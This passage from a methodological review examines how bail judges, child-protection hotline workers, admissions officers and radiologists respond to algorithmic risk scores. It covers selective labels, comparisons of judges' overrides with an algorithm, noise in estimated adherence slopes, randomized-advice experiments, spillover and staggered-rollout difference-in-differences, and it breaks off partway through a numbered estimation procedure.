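A smaller spread between deciders therefore makes it harder to evaluate the discretion that remains. The office would need about 6.7 times as many cases per decider to regain its earlier precision, because the between-decider variance has fallen by that factor. Even then, the estimates from before and after the algorithm would describe different families, because the close cases after the algorithm are those on which people still disagree after seeing the same score.

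### When only one decision reveals the outcome

At the hotline, researchers can look for later injuries whether or not anyone investigated. Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because the records show misconduct only for defendants whom a judge released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

The problem is most serious for overrides, because if the software recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the recommendation was right. Evaluating the software only on released defendants can make it look better or worse than it is, because judges may have detained the people for whom its recommendations were wrong.

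Despite this gap in the records, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm and reported that the algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone. That left open whether judges who see an algorithm's advice improve on it. The same year, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. But a high override rate isn't always a sign of poor judgement. A 2022 study led by Amy Finkelstein found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

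Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use random assignment to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant were released. A judge who releases nearly everyone in a random sample of defendants will see a misconduct rate close to the rate for all defendants. Few courts have such a judge, but researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fit a line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80% see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. Arnold and colleagues used this approach in New York City and found that a machine-learning algorithm would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

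### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues use the same idea to test whether judges' overrides help. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to introduce a risk assessment for bail. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked in rotation, so chance determined who heard a case within a given shift and period.

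Each judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included details that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and a full description of the charges. The judges usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They could override the recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall. The recommendation still affected their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from release to detention.

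A judge may override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people than it recommends, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Only the second reason bears on her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match the benchmark no matter how lenient she is.

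The misconduct rate under the algorithm has to be extrapolated, since judges detained some of the people it would release. Angelova and colleagues calculated each judge's release and misconduct rates among defendants with scores at or below a cut-off, fitted a line to those rates, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. For all defendants it gave 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 points. Repeating this for other cut-offs produced a benchmark for every release rate in the data. Shrinkage is again important because individual judges' results are noisy, so the study estimates the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm with a correction for sampling error, instead of counting the judges whose raw rates are worse.

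"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points, or 15% of its average level. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Other evidence also suggests that many judges chose badly, since released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with the 14.7% expected if the court had released everyone.

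Releasing everyone would still have increased misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13 of every 100 arrested people went on to commit misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have raised that to nearly 15. The result therefore means that the judges did poorly at choosing whom to detain, even though detention prevented some misconduct.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The differences between judges persisted over time. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, when a judge's first-half results predicted 1 point more misconduct than the algorithm, the second half had 0.69 points more on average, with a standard error of 0.27.

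### What sets the better judges apart

The better judges didn't override more or less often than the others. Angelova and colleagues also found no significant relationship between performance and years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, with a standard error of 12.

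The two groups also used the information behind the algorithm's score similarly, releasing similar shares of defendants at each risk level and giving similar extra weight to facts such as being on probation. The gap in their performance seems to come from information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded inputs to the score. The better judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The better judges were therefore adding useful information when they departed from the predictions.

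Some of the weaker judges' mistakes are visible in the files. Compared with the better judges, they were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which were only weakly related to risk, and more likely to release people with recorded aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, and less often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

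The study also looked at judges' shifts after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such a case gives a judge almost no information about the next defendant, yet the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely changed. Both estimates have standard errors of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is a little under two standard errors from zero.

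In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. This fits the other evidence, but the survey was small and relied on the judges' own accounts of what they do.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence on what distinguishes the better judges suggestive, because the sample has only 62 judges. The better group is also loosely defined. Angelova and colleagues included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some members probably do worse than it, and the group isn't the same as the 10% of judges who outperform it. An institution could more safely use these findings to design training than to decide which judges may override the algorithm's advice.

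### Judges who differ in skill, rankings or aims

The simple leniency design is unreliable if deciders differ in skill as well as strictness. It relies on monotonicity, which implies that all deciders rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Unskilled deciders rank cases badly, so a generally lenient decider will inevitably be stricter than a generally strict one in some cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2022 study of radiologists by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency.

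Two judges who rank defendants identically and release the same share must release the same people, so their misconduct rates must also match. Brigham Frandsen, Lars Lefgren and Emily Leslie built a test on this principle in 2023. If deciders with equal leniency have clearly different average outcomes, then at least one of monotonicity, exclusion and random assignment fails. At the same release rate, a bail judge at the 90th percentile of misconduct had a rate 6.6 points higher than one at the 10th. If caseloads were equal, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a real gap of about 5 points.

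A leniency design could therefore, in principle, give misleading answers about such judges. The size of the error depends on how often reversals happen and how much the effects differ in those cases. Henrik Sigstad has studied judges who sit on panels, where several people decide the same case and reversals are visible. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, he concluded that strict monotonicity often fails but that the disagreements are too mild to bias the estimates much. Judges who sit alone may disagree more, because panel judges hear each other's views.

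The Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie test is valid only when there are few deciders, and it tests strict monotonicity when the average version would be enough. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose another check, which uses UJIVE to estimate what share of the close cases had a particular outcome. A share can't be below zero or above one, so an estimate outside that range would show that an assumption had failed. All their estimates for the startup patents passed, but nobody has yet worked out how often this check would catch a real violation. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that uses more of the information in the data. When applied to records from a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, it rejected the design's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

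Running the design separately for each level of advice should remove the reversals that arise because some deciders follow the score more closely than others. It also leaves fewer cases per decider in each group, which lowers F.

Angelova and colleagues' method doesn't require monotonicity, so differences in skill don't invalidate it, but it does depend on extending the line to 100% correctly. When they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants fell from 14.7% to 13.5%, which makes the judges look slightly worse. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without using random assignment, the same best and worst assumptions would allow that share to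 be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The general results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also give only a range of possible answers when a decider sees information that the records lack.

The software's advice can make the extrapolation easier or harder. If every judge releases nearly all the defendants the software recommends releasing, researchers observe almost all of those defendants' outcomes and need to extrapolate very little. But if the judges also detain everyone else, researchers have no outcomes for that group and can't tell whether detaining them was a mistake.

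A judge may also do worse than the algorithm because she has a different goal. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but 91% of them did worse than the algorithm even when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. Results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests considered separately. Within every group they examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential more equally than the algorithm would have, but those judges tended to be the more accurate ones, so concern for fairness doesn't explain why the others predicted poorly.

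These checks can't rule out every private motive. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant to avoid blame may know that the risk is low, and advice can change how much blame the judge expects. Albright interprets the effect of lenient recommendations on bail judges as consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions. The figures show that the judges did worse by the legal standard, but not that they all misjudged the risk.

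The approach is less suitable where the law allows several aims. A sentencing judge may weigh punishment and rehabilitation as well as the risk of reoffending, and a university may want a varied class as well as good grades. An override that looks like a mistake judged by the one recorded outcome may serve another legitimate aim, and random assignment alone can't distinguish the two.

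## Measuring how differently people respond to the same advice

Two caseworkers can screen in the same share of reports even if one follows a high score from the software almost automatically and the other gives it little weight. A family's chance of an investigation would then depend heavily on who handled the report. To detect this, a researcher needs to measure how strongly each caseworker's decisions vary with the software's advice, as well as the share of reports each one screens in.

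### A rate and a slope for each decider

Let $x$ be the score of a report and $\bar{x}$ the average score in the office. The simplest description of decider $j$ is a straight line:

$$p_j(x)=\alpha_j+\beta_j(x-\bar{x}).$$

Here $p_j(x)$ is the share of reports with score $x$ that the decider screens in. The intercept $\alpha_j$ is the decider's rate at the average score. The slope $\beta_j$ measures adherence as the number of percentage points the rate rises for each extra point of score. If the advice is a yes-or-no recommendation, $x$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the slope is the decider's rate when the advice is yes minus their rate when it is no.

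Suppose the reports at the hotline are spread evenly over the scores from 1 to 20, so the average score is 10.5. Caseworkers A and B both screen in 50% of reports at the average score. For each additional point of score, A's rate rises by 4 percentage points and B's by 1.

| Score | A screens in | B screens in | Gap | Spread if half the office decides like A and half like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
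| 1 | 12% | 40.5% | 28.5 points | 14.3 points |
| 6 | 32% | 45.5% | 13.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 10.5 (average) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 68% | 54.5% | 13.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 88% | 59.5% | 28.5 points | 14.3 points |

A and B both screen in half of all reports, but their rates at a given score differ by an average of 15 percentage points. If B had handled A's 500 reports, at least 75 families would have had a different decision. This difference is part of the stable pattern noise that overall rates leave out.

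For a whole office, let $\sigma_\alpha$ be the standard deviation of the deciders' intercepts, $\sigma_\beta$ the standard deviation of their slopes and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The variance between deciders at score $x$ is then

$$\sigma^2(x)=\sigma_\alpha^2+2\rho\,\sigma_\alpha\sigma_\beta(x-\bar{x})+\sigma_\beta^2(x-\bar{x})^2.$$

In the example, $\sigma_\alpha$ is zero and $\sigma_\beta$ is 1.5, so the spread grows by 1.5 points for every point of distance from the average score. The lines don't have to cross at the average. In some offices everyone may agree about the most dangerous reports and disagree about the mild ones, so the spread is smallest near the top of the scale. A study should therefore report the spread at several scores. For a single figure, it can average the variance over all cases, which gives $\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\beta^2 s_x^2$, where $s_x$ is the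 standard deviation of the scores. In the example $s_x$ is 5.8, and taking the square root of the average variance gives a spread of 8.7 points.

A straight line is only an approximation. If the office has a rule for high scores, the rates may jump at the cut-off, and a separate rate for each band of scores then describes the decision-makers better.

### How noise imitates differences in adherence

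Estimated slopes contain sampling noise, just as estimated rates do. If decider $j$ has $n_j$ cases and $v$ is the variance of a single decision around the line, the standard error of the slope is about

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta_j)\approx\sqrt{\frac{v}{n_j\,s_x^2}}.$$

With 200 reports per caseworker and decisions about as variable as coin flips, the standard error of each caseworker's fitted slope is 0.6 percentage points per point of score. An error in the slope has the largest effect on the fitted rate at the ends of the scale. If 40 caseworkers had identical habits, their fitted rates would still have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points at the average score and 6.8 at a score of 1 or 20. A plot of the 40 lines would fan out towards both ends, which is the same pattern that real differences in adherence produce.

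The same correction applies to the slopes as to the rates. If the 40 estimated slopes had a standard deviation of 0.8, the corrected standard deviation would be √(0.64 − 0.38), or about 0.5.

Estimating a caseworker's slope usually takes more cases than estimating their rate. If the true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.3, each caseworker would need about 835 reports for real differences to make up half of the observed variance.

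Reporting the intercept at a score of zero, as many regressions do, can create a false correlation between intercepts and slopes. Zero is far from most of the data, so a line that noise has made too steep will also start too low. With the scores in this example, the estimated intercepts and slopes of identical deciders would have a correlation of about −0.88. A researcher might conclude that the strictest people rely most on the software, even though the deciders don't differ at all. Measuring the intercept at the average score removes nearly all of this false correlation.

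### Experienced and newer workers at a hotline

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared slopes between groups of workers at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. The county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016, and the data cover 28,736 referrals that 76 workers handled between December 2016 and the end of 2019. Eleven senior workers had screened at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived. Sixteen junior workers started after it arrived and screened at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

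The groups saw similar scores, with averages between 13.0 and 13.3. The regression controlled for the month, the supervisor and the recorded details of each referral, such as the type of allegation. Each extra point of score was associated with an increase in the chance of screening in of 0.8 percentage points among senior workers and 1.1 among junior workers. The difference of 0.3 had a standard error of 0.14. Junior workers also screened in fewer referrals at every score. The estimates imply a gap of nearly 10 percentage points at a score of 1, about 6 at the average score and just under 4 at a score of 20.

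One possible explanation is that people who had done the job without a score rely on it less. Another is that the groups received different kinds of referrals. Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff. If senior workers received the referrals that sounded worse than their low scores suggested, they would screen in more low-scoring referrals, and their slope would look flatter even if they used the score the same way junior workers did. The groups had similar average scores, but their callers may still have differed.

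The slopes also include the effect of a rule that applied to everyone. When the risk score for a child's removal from home was 18 or more, only a supervisor could screen the referral out. In a subset of 1,494 such referrals, the office still screened out 37%.

Until February 2019, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers often saw a score that was too low. They didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed and the corrected score for 14,475 referrals. At the same displayed score, workers screened in about 12 percentage points more often when the score was too low than when it was right. Senior, junior and temporary workers adjusted by nearly the same amount, 14 to 15 points on referrals outside the mandatory rule. So although newer workers' decisions followed the score a little more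 closely, there is no sign that they were worse at noticing when it understated the risk.

### Agreeing with advice without responding to it

Adherence rates are hard to interpret because a decision-maker whose decisions match the advice may have reached the same conclusion independently. In a RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release defendants less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. But a judge's rate of following these recommendations is the share of defendants recommended for release whom the judge releases, so a lenient judge who never looked at the recommendations would still have a high rate. Judges with high rates released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates,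 which could reflect either the influence of the recommendations or the judges' own leniency.

Slopes have the same weakness. In Allegheny County, the slope for senior workers was 1.8 points per point of score before Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral, and 0.8 after. More than half of the apparent response to the score therefore reflected these factors. Some of the remaining 0.8 could reflect facts that workers learned on the phone but that aren't in the files.

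Decision-makers can agree with an algorithm's scores without being much influenced by them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment in university admissions during the 2021–22 cycle, in which officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The models disagreed on 14,305 applications, by about two tenths of the ranking on average. On these, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Yet admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, from the lowest tenth to the highest, so a fitted slope would have suggested that officers relied on the score. The officers' decisions and the models' scores largely agreed because both were based on much the same applications.

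The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the data are still consistent with an effect that would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. They do rule out that officers mostly followed the score. The average could also be close to zero because officers responded in different ways, for instance if some gave weight to a high score and others distrusted it. Checking this requires estimating each officer's own response.

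### Randomizing the advice as well as the decider

Randomly assigning cases lets researchers compare decision-makers with each other. Randomizing whether a decision-maker sees the advice on each case also lets researchers compare the same person's decisions with and without it. The software should still calculate a score when it hides the advice, so that researchers can compare cases with the same score.

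Suppose the hotline runs such an experiment, and consider only the reports with low scores, where the advice is in effect to screen out. A lottery assigns each report to A or B, and a second lottery determines whether that person sees the score.

| | Screens in without seeing the score | Screens in after seeing the score | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 25% | −20 points |
| B | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
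| Gap between A and B | 10 points | 25 points | 15 points |

The gap between A and B in each column shows how much it matters who decides. It is 10 points without the score and 25 with it. Each row shows how much the score changes one person's decisions. The 15 points in the corner are what statisticians call the interaction, which is both the difference between A's and B's responses to the score and the amount by which the score widens the gap between them.

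Measuring the 15-point difference requires randomly assigning both the caseworkers and the advice. If only the caseworkers were randomly assigned, the office would see the 25-point gap but wouldn't know whether A responded to the score or was always stricter about investigating minor reports. If only the advice were randomly assigned, the office could measure how A and B each responded to it on their own reports. But if A worked nights and B worked days, the 15-point difference could come from the kinds of reports they handled rather than from how they respond to advice.

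The interaction is harder to measure than the average effect of the advice. With 500 low-scoring reports in each of the four cells, the average effect across the two caseworkers would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and the interaction would have one of 4.3. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many reports.

The same experiment also corrects the slope, because a decider's response to the advice can be measured as the slope with the score visible minus the slope with it hidden. Suppose that across all scores A's slope is 4 points with the score visible and 2 with it hidden, while B's is 1 in both cases. A's own judgment already agrees with the software to some extent, and seeing the score adds 2 points to the slope. B also screens in more reports as the score rises, but does so equally when the score is hidden. Comparing overall rates could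 miss A's response, because A may screen in more high-scoring reports and fewer low-scoring ones after seeing the score and still end the year with the same total.

With many deciders, the researcher estimates a response for each one and then calculates how much the responses vary. Let $\sigma_0$ be the spread without advice, $\sigma_1$ the spread with it, and $\tau_j$ the effect of the advice on decider $j$'s rate. Then

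$$\sigma_1^2=\sigma_0^2+\text{Var}(\tau_j)+2\,\text{Cov}(\theta_{j0},\tau_j),$$

where $\theta_{j0}$ is the decider's rate without advice. If the spread is 5 points both with and without advice, the responses could still have a standard deviation of 5 points, as long as people with high rates tended to reduce them. The advice would then have changed many decisions and partly reordered the deciders, and the spread would show no trace of it.

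Estimates of each decider's response are also noisy. With 100 advised and 100 unadvised cases, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. This noise inflates the standard deviation of the estimated responses, which therefore needs the same correction as rates and slopes before anyone describes some staff as followers and others as sceptics.

### Kentucky's judges after 2011

Institutions rarely run the full experiment, but a policy change can approximate half of it. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge soon after an arrest and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. The officer could already report whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants, about 90% of cases, without money bail. A judge could override it by giving a reason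 as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, as the control group. Release without money bail rose by 15 points from 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the call, which may explain part of the increase. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk and attributed 4.6 to 6.2 points there to the recommendation itself.

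Most judges still often departed from the advice. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37.

An earlier version of Albright's paper examines how judges differed in their response to the recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, although the recommendation was the same for both. Individual judges might have applied it unequally by race, or judges with many Black defendants might have responded less to it for all defendants. Albright tested this by allowing each judge separate release rates before and after the law. This removed about three quarters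 of the racial difference, so most of it came from differences between judges. Among 114 judges with at least 50 decisions in each period, a 10-point higher share of Black defendants in a judge's caseload was associated with a 4.1-point smaller response.

Differences in how closely judges follow the advice can therefore create a disparity even when neither the advice nor any individual judge treats defendants unequally. The evidence for why the judges differed is weaker. Kentucky's judges are elected and work in particular counties, so their defendants weren't randomly assigned and may not be comparable. The link between adherence and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. Estimates for individual judges are also noisy. For a judge with 50 decisions in each period, the change in rate has a standard error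 of nearly 10 percentage points. The main text of the April 2025 version omits this comparison of judges, which is best treated as preliminary.

### Do weaker deciders gain more?

Institutions care about adherence partly because they hope advice will help their weaker staff most. A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Feiyang Yu, tested this with 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays for 15 diagnostic tasks with and without an algorithm's predictions. The benefit varied between radiologists, and years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably identify those who gained. Radiologists who performed worse without the predictions did not consistently gain more from them, and inaccurate predictions made performance worse.

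Measurement noise can easily produce the opposite result, making weaker radiologists seem to gain more from the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm helps nobody and all radiologists are equally good, but each person's unaided accuracy is measured on a limited number of images. Those who had bad luck will look weak, and their results will tend to return to normal when they read other images with the algorithm, so they will seem to have improved. If both measurements are equally noisy, the correlation between unaided accuracy and apparent gain will be about −0.7. A researcher can avoid this by using half of each radiologist's unaided readings to measure skill and the other half to calculate the gain.

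The same error can affect studies of leniency. Decision-makers whose rates were highest before the advice will tend to show the largest falls afterwards, even if nobody changed how they decide, and this makes it look as if the advice moved outliers closer to the average.

### A pretrial trial with one judge

The best-known experiment that randomized advice to a judge took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score with a recommendation attached, before setting bail. The county was changing its pretrial system at the same time. A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* lists shorter waits before the first court appearance, more text-message reminders and more citations in place of arrests. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of these changes with the effect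 of the score, but in the trial they affected cases with and without the printout alike.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the trial to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the advice, and the algorithm alone. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so its results have to be inferred from the cases the judge decided.

The judge can mistakenly release someone who goes on to commit misconduct, or mistakenly demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Selective labels hide the second kind of mistake, but the lottery gives the groups with and without the printout the same share of people who would behave well. Each additional one whom the judge releases is therefore one fewer wrongly required to pay, and

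$$\text{change in mistakes}=\text{change in releases with misconduct}-\text{change in releases without misconduct}.$$

Suppose that in every 100 cases without the printout, the judge releases 70 people, of whom 12 commit misconduct and 58 don't. With the printout, the judge releases 75, of whom 13 commit misconduct and 62 don't. The printout leads to one more mistaken release and four fewer mistaken demands for cash bail, so the judge makes three fewer mistakes per 100 cases. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many defendants in total would have behaved well if released. The algorithm alone is harder to evaluate, because it would release some people on whom the judge imposed cash bail and whose behavior if released is unknown, so the data give only a range of possible answers.

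*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* recounts that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that the advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

With only one judge, the trial can't measure how differently judges respond to the advice. A second judge would provide only one difference, too little to estimate the spread well. By the earlier formula for the uncertainty of a variance, the standard error would be 141% of the estimate with two judges, 71% with five and 23% with 40, even with unlimited cases. The Kentucky figures suggest that a second judge in Dane County might have followed the recommendations far more or far less often. A trial with few judges can therefore show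 that a tool changes decisions in one courtroom, but a weak average effect there isn't evidence that judges in general ignore it.

### When advice on one case changes another

Showing the advice on randomly chosen cases assumes that a decider handles the other cases as if the advice didn't exist, which is often doubtful. After a few months with the score, a caseworker may learn that it rises sharply with the number of earlier referrals and start to weigh them more heavily even when the score is hidden. A caseworker may also take extra care over reports without a score, or treat a missing score as a sign that something is wrong. After seeing three very high scores, a caseworker may find the next report mild by comparison.

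A 2025 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu models several ways people decide with the help of a prediction. It shows that in each model, the decision about one person depends on what the decider saw about others. Standard estimates from such trials assume that one case's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and this dependence violates that assumption.

In the four-cell example, suppose A learns from the score, and A's rate on low-scoring reports without a visible score falls from 45% to 35%, while the rate with the score stays at 25%. A's estimated response is then 10 points instead of 20. B has learned nothing, so B's estimate stays at 5, and the difference between them shrinks from 15 points to 5. This kind of learning hides differences in adherence most where they are largest, because the people who take the advice most seriously also carry the most over to their other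 cases.

The admissions experiment avoids part of the problem, since every application came with a score and no officer had to switch between advised and unadvised cases. It therefore measures how much a different score changes the decision, but not the effect of having a score at all. Its analysis still assumes that the score on one application doesn't affect the decision on another. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes that the limited number of places could break this assumption, but that the effect should be negligible with nearly 20,000 applicants.

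An office can check for spillover by randomly assigning some caseworkers to see the score on 20% of their reports and others on 80%. If there is no spillover, the two groups' decisions on reports without a score should be the same on average. If the 80% group's decisions on those reports are closer to what the software would recommend, the advice is spilling over. Each caseworker's record from before the tool arrived also helps, because there was no advice to learn from then.

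The alternative is to randomize the advice in larger units. If some deciders always see it, others never do, and the two groups don't talk to each other, nobody carries lessons from cases with the advice to cases without it. The office can then compare the spread in the two groups, but it can't measure any one person's response, because it sees each person in only one condition. If deciders switch between weeks with the advice and weeks without it, the office can measure individual responses, but lessons from one week may carry over into the next.

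Studies that switch each decision-maker between having advice and not having it also need to allow for change over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac which found that judges in Virginia used risk scores less as the years went by. If every decision-maker started with advice and finished without it, a decline like this would look like part of the effect of removing the score. Studies should therefore also randomize the order of the two conditions for each decision-maker.

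## Tracking discretion through a staggered rollout of an algorithm

An office can measure how much decisions vary between its decision-makers in the year before it adopts a tool and again in the year after. The comparison shows whether their decisions became more alike, but not whether the tool was the reason, because other things also change in two years. If an institution introduces the tool in different offices at different dates (a staggered rollout), the offices that don't have it yet show what would probably have happened without it.

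### Other reasons for the spread to change

Among the 40 deciders in the example, the corrected variance fell from 23.5 to 3.5 squared points after the algorithm arrived. The correction removes variation due to chance, but staff turnover could still explain much of the fall. Suppose that two of the 40 were 12 points more lenient than average and two were 12 points stricter. These four would account for 4 × 144 / 40, or 14.4, of the 23.5 squared points. If they retired and people of average leniency replaced them, the standard deviation would fall from 4.8 points to 3.0 without anyone changing how they decide. Turnover on this scale is common over longer periods. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) reports that more than half of active US federal judges had taken office since the sentencing guidelines of 1987.

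The mix of cases can change too. If more applicants have clear-cut claims, deciders will agree more often. Caseload affects the decisions themselves as well as the noise, since people with less time per case may decide differently, as patent examiners do. Institutions also rarely introduce software alone. It tends to come with training, new written guidance or a new manager, any of which could make deciders' decisions more alike.

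### Using offices that adopt later

Let $V$ be the corrected variance between deciders in an office. If office E has adopted the tool and office L is still waiting for it, the estimated effect is

$$(V_{E,\text{after}}-V_{E,\text{before}})-(V_{L,\text{after}}-V_{L,\text{before}}).$$

Suppose the variance falls from 23.5 to 3.5 in office E and from 22 to 15 over the same two years in office L. Subtracting L's fall of 7 squared points from E's fall of 20 leaves a fall of 13 due to the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool the variance would have changed by the same amount in both offices.

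That assumption is riskier for a variance than for an average. Suppose the tool does nothing, but a training course in both offices halves every decider's distance from the office average, which cuts the variance to a quarter. The variance falls by 27 in an office that started at 36 squared points, and by 12 in one that started at 16. A researcher would wrongly credit the tool with the difference of 15. Comparing percentage changes would solve the problem here, but percentages become erratic when a corrected variance is close to zero or negative. It is safer to compare offices that started with a similar spread, and to check that their variances moved together for several years before the first adoption.

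### Why the usual regression can mislead

With many offices and dates, researchers have usually run a two-way fixed-effects regression, which has a constant for each office, a constant for each year and an indicator for whether the office has the tool. It works if the tool has the same effect everywhere from the first day, but it can give badly wrong estimates if the effect grows over time.

Suppose the tool lowers the variance by 4 squared points in an office's first year of using it and by 12 in the second, and nothing else changes.

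| Corrected variance (squared points) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office, adopts at the start of year 2 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Late office, adopts at the start of year 3 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The tool reduced the variance in every office and year that had it, yet the regression's estimate is zero. The estimate is the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early office's variance falls by 4 while the late office's stays the same, which gives the correct answer of −4. From year 2 to year 3, the regression uses the early office as the comparison for the late one. The late office's variance falls by 4, but the early office's falls by 8 because the tool's effect there is still growing. The difference is +4, as if the tool had increased the variance among deciders.

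Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that this happens in general, because the two-way regression is a weighted average of all such pairwise comparisons, including those that use earlier adopters as the comparison group. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a remedy the same year. They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, comparing each group only with offices that don't yet have the tool, and then average these effects with weights that the researcher chooses explicitly.

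In the example, their approach gives −4 for the early office in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because by then both offices have the tool. To estimate the effect after two years, an institution therefore has to leave at least one office without the tool for that long.

### A procedure for the spread

These methods need an outcome for each decider in each period, but a variance describes a whole office. Multiplying the results from two halves of a decider's caseload, as in the split-sample estimate of the spread, gives an outcome for each decider. The procedure below combines standard parts but is not an established method, so a researcher should try it on simulated data before relying on it.

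1. In each office, keep the deciders who handled randomly assigned cases both before and after the adoption date. Choose the minimum number of cases in advance, and apply the same dates to the comparison offices.
2. Split each decider's cases in each period at random into halves A and B, keeping any batch of cases together.
3. Calculate the decider's rate in each half and subtract the office's average rate for that half.
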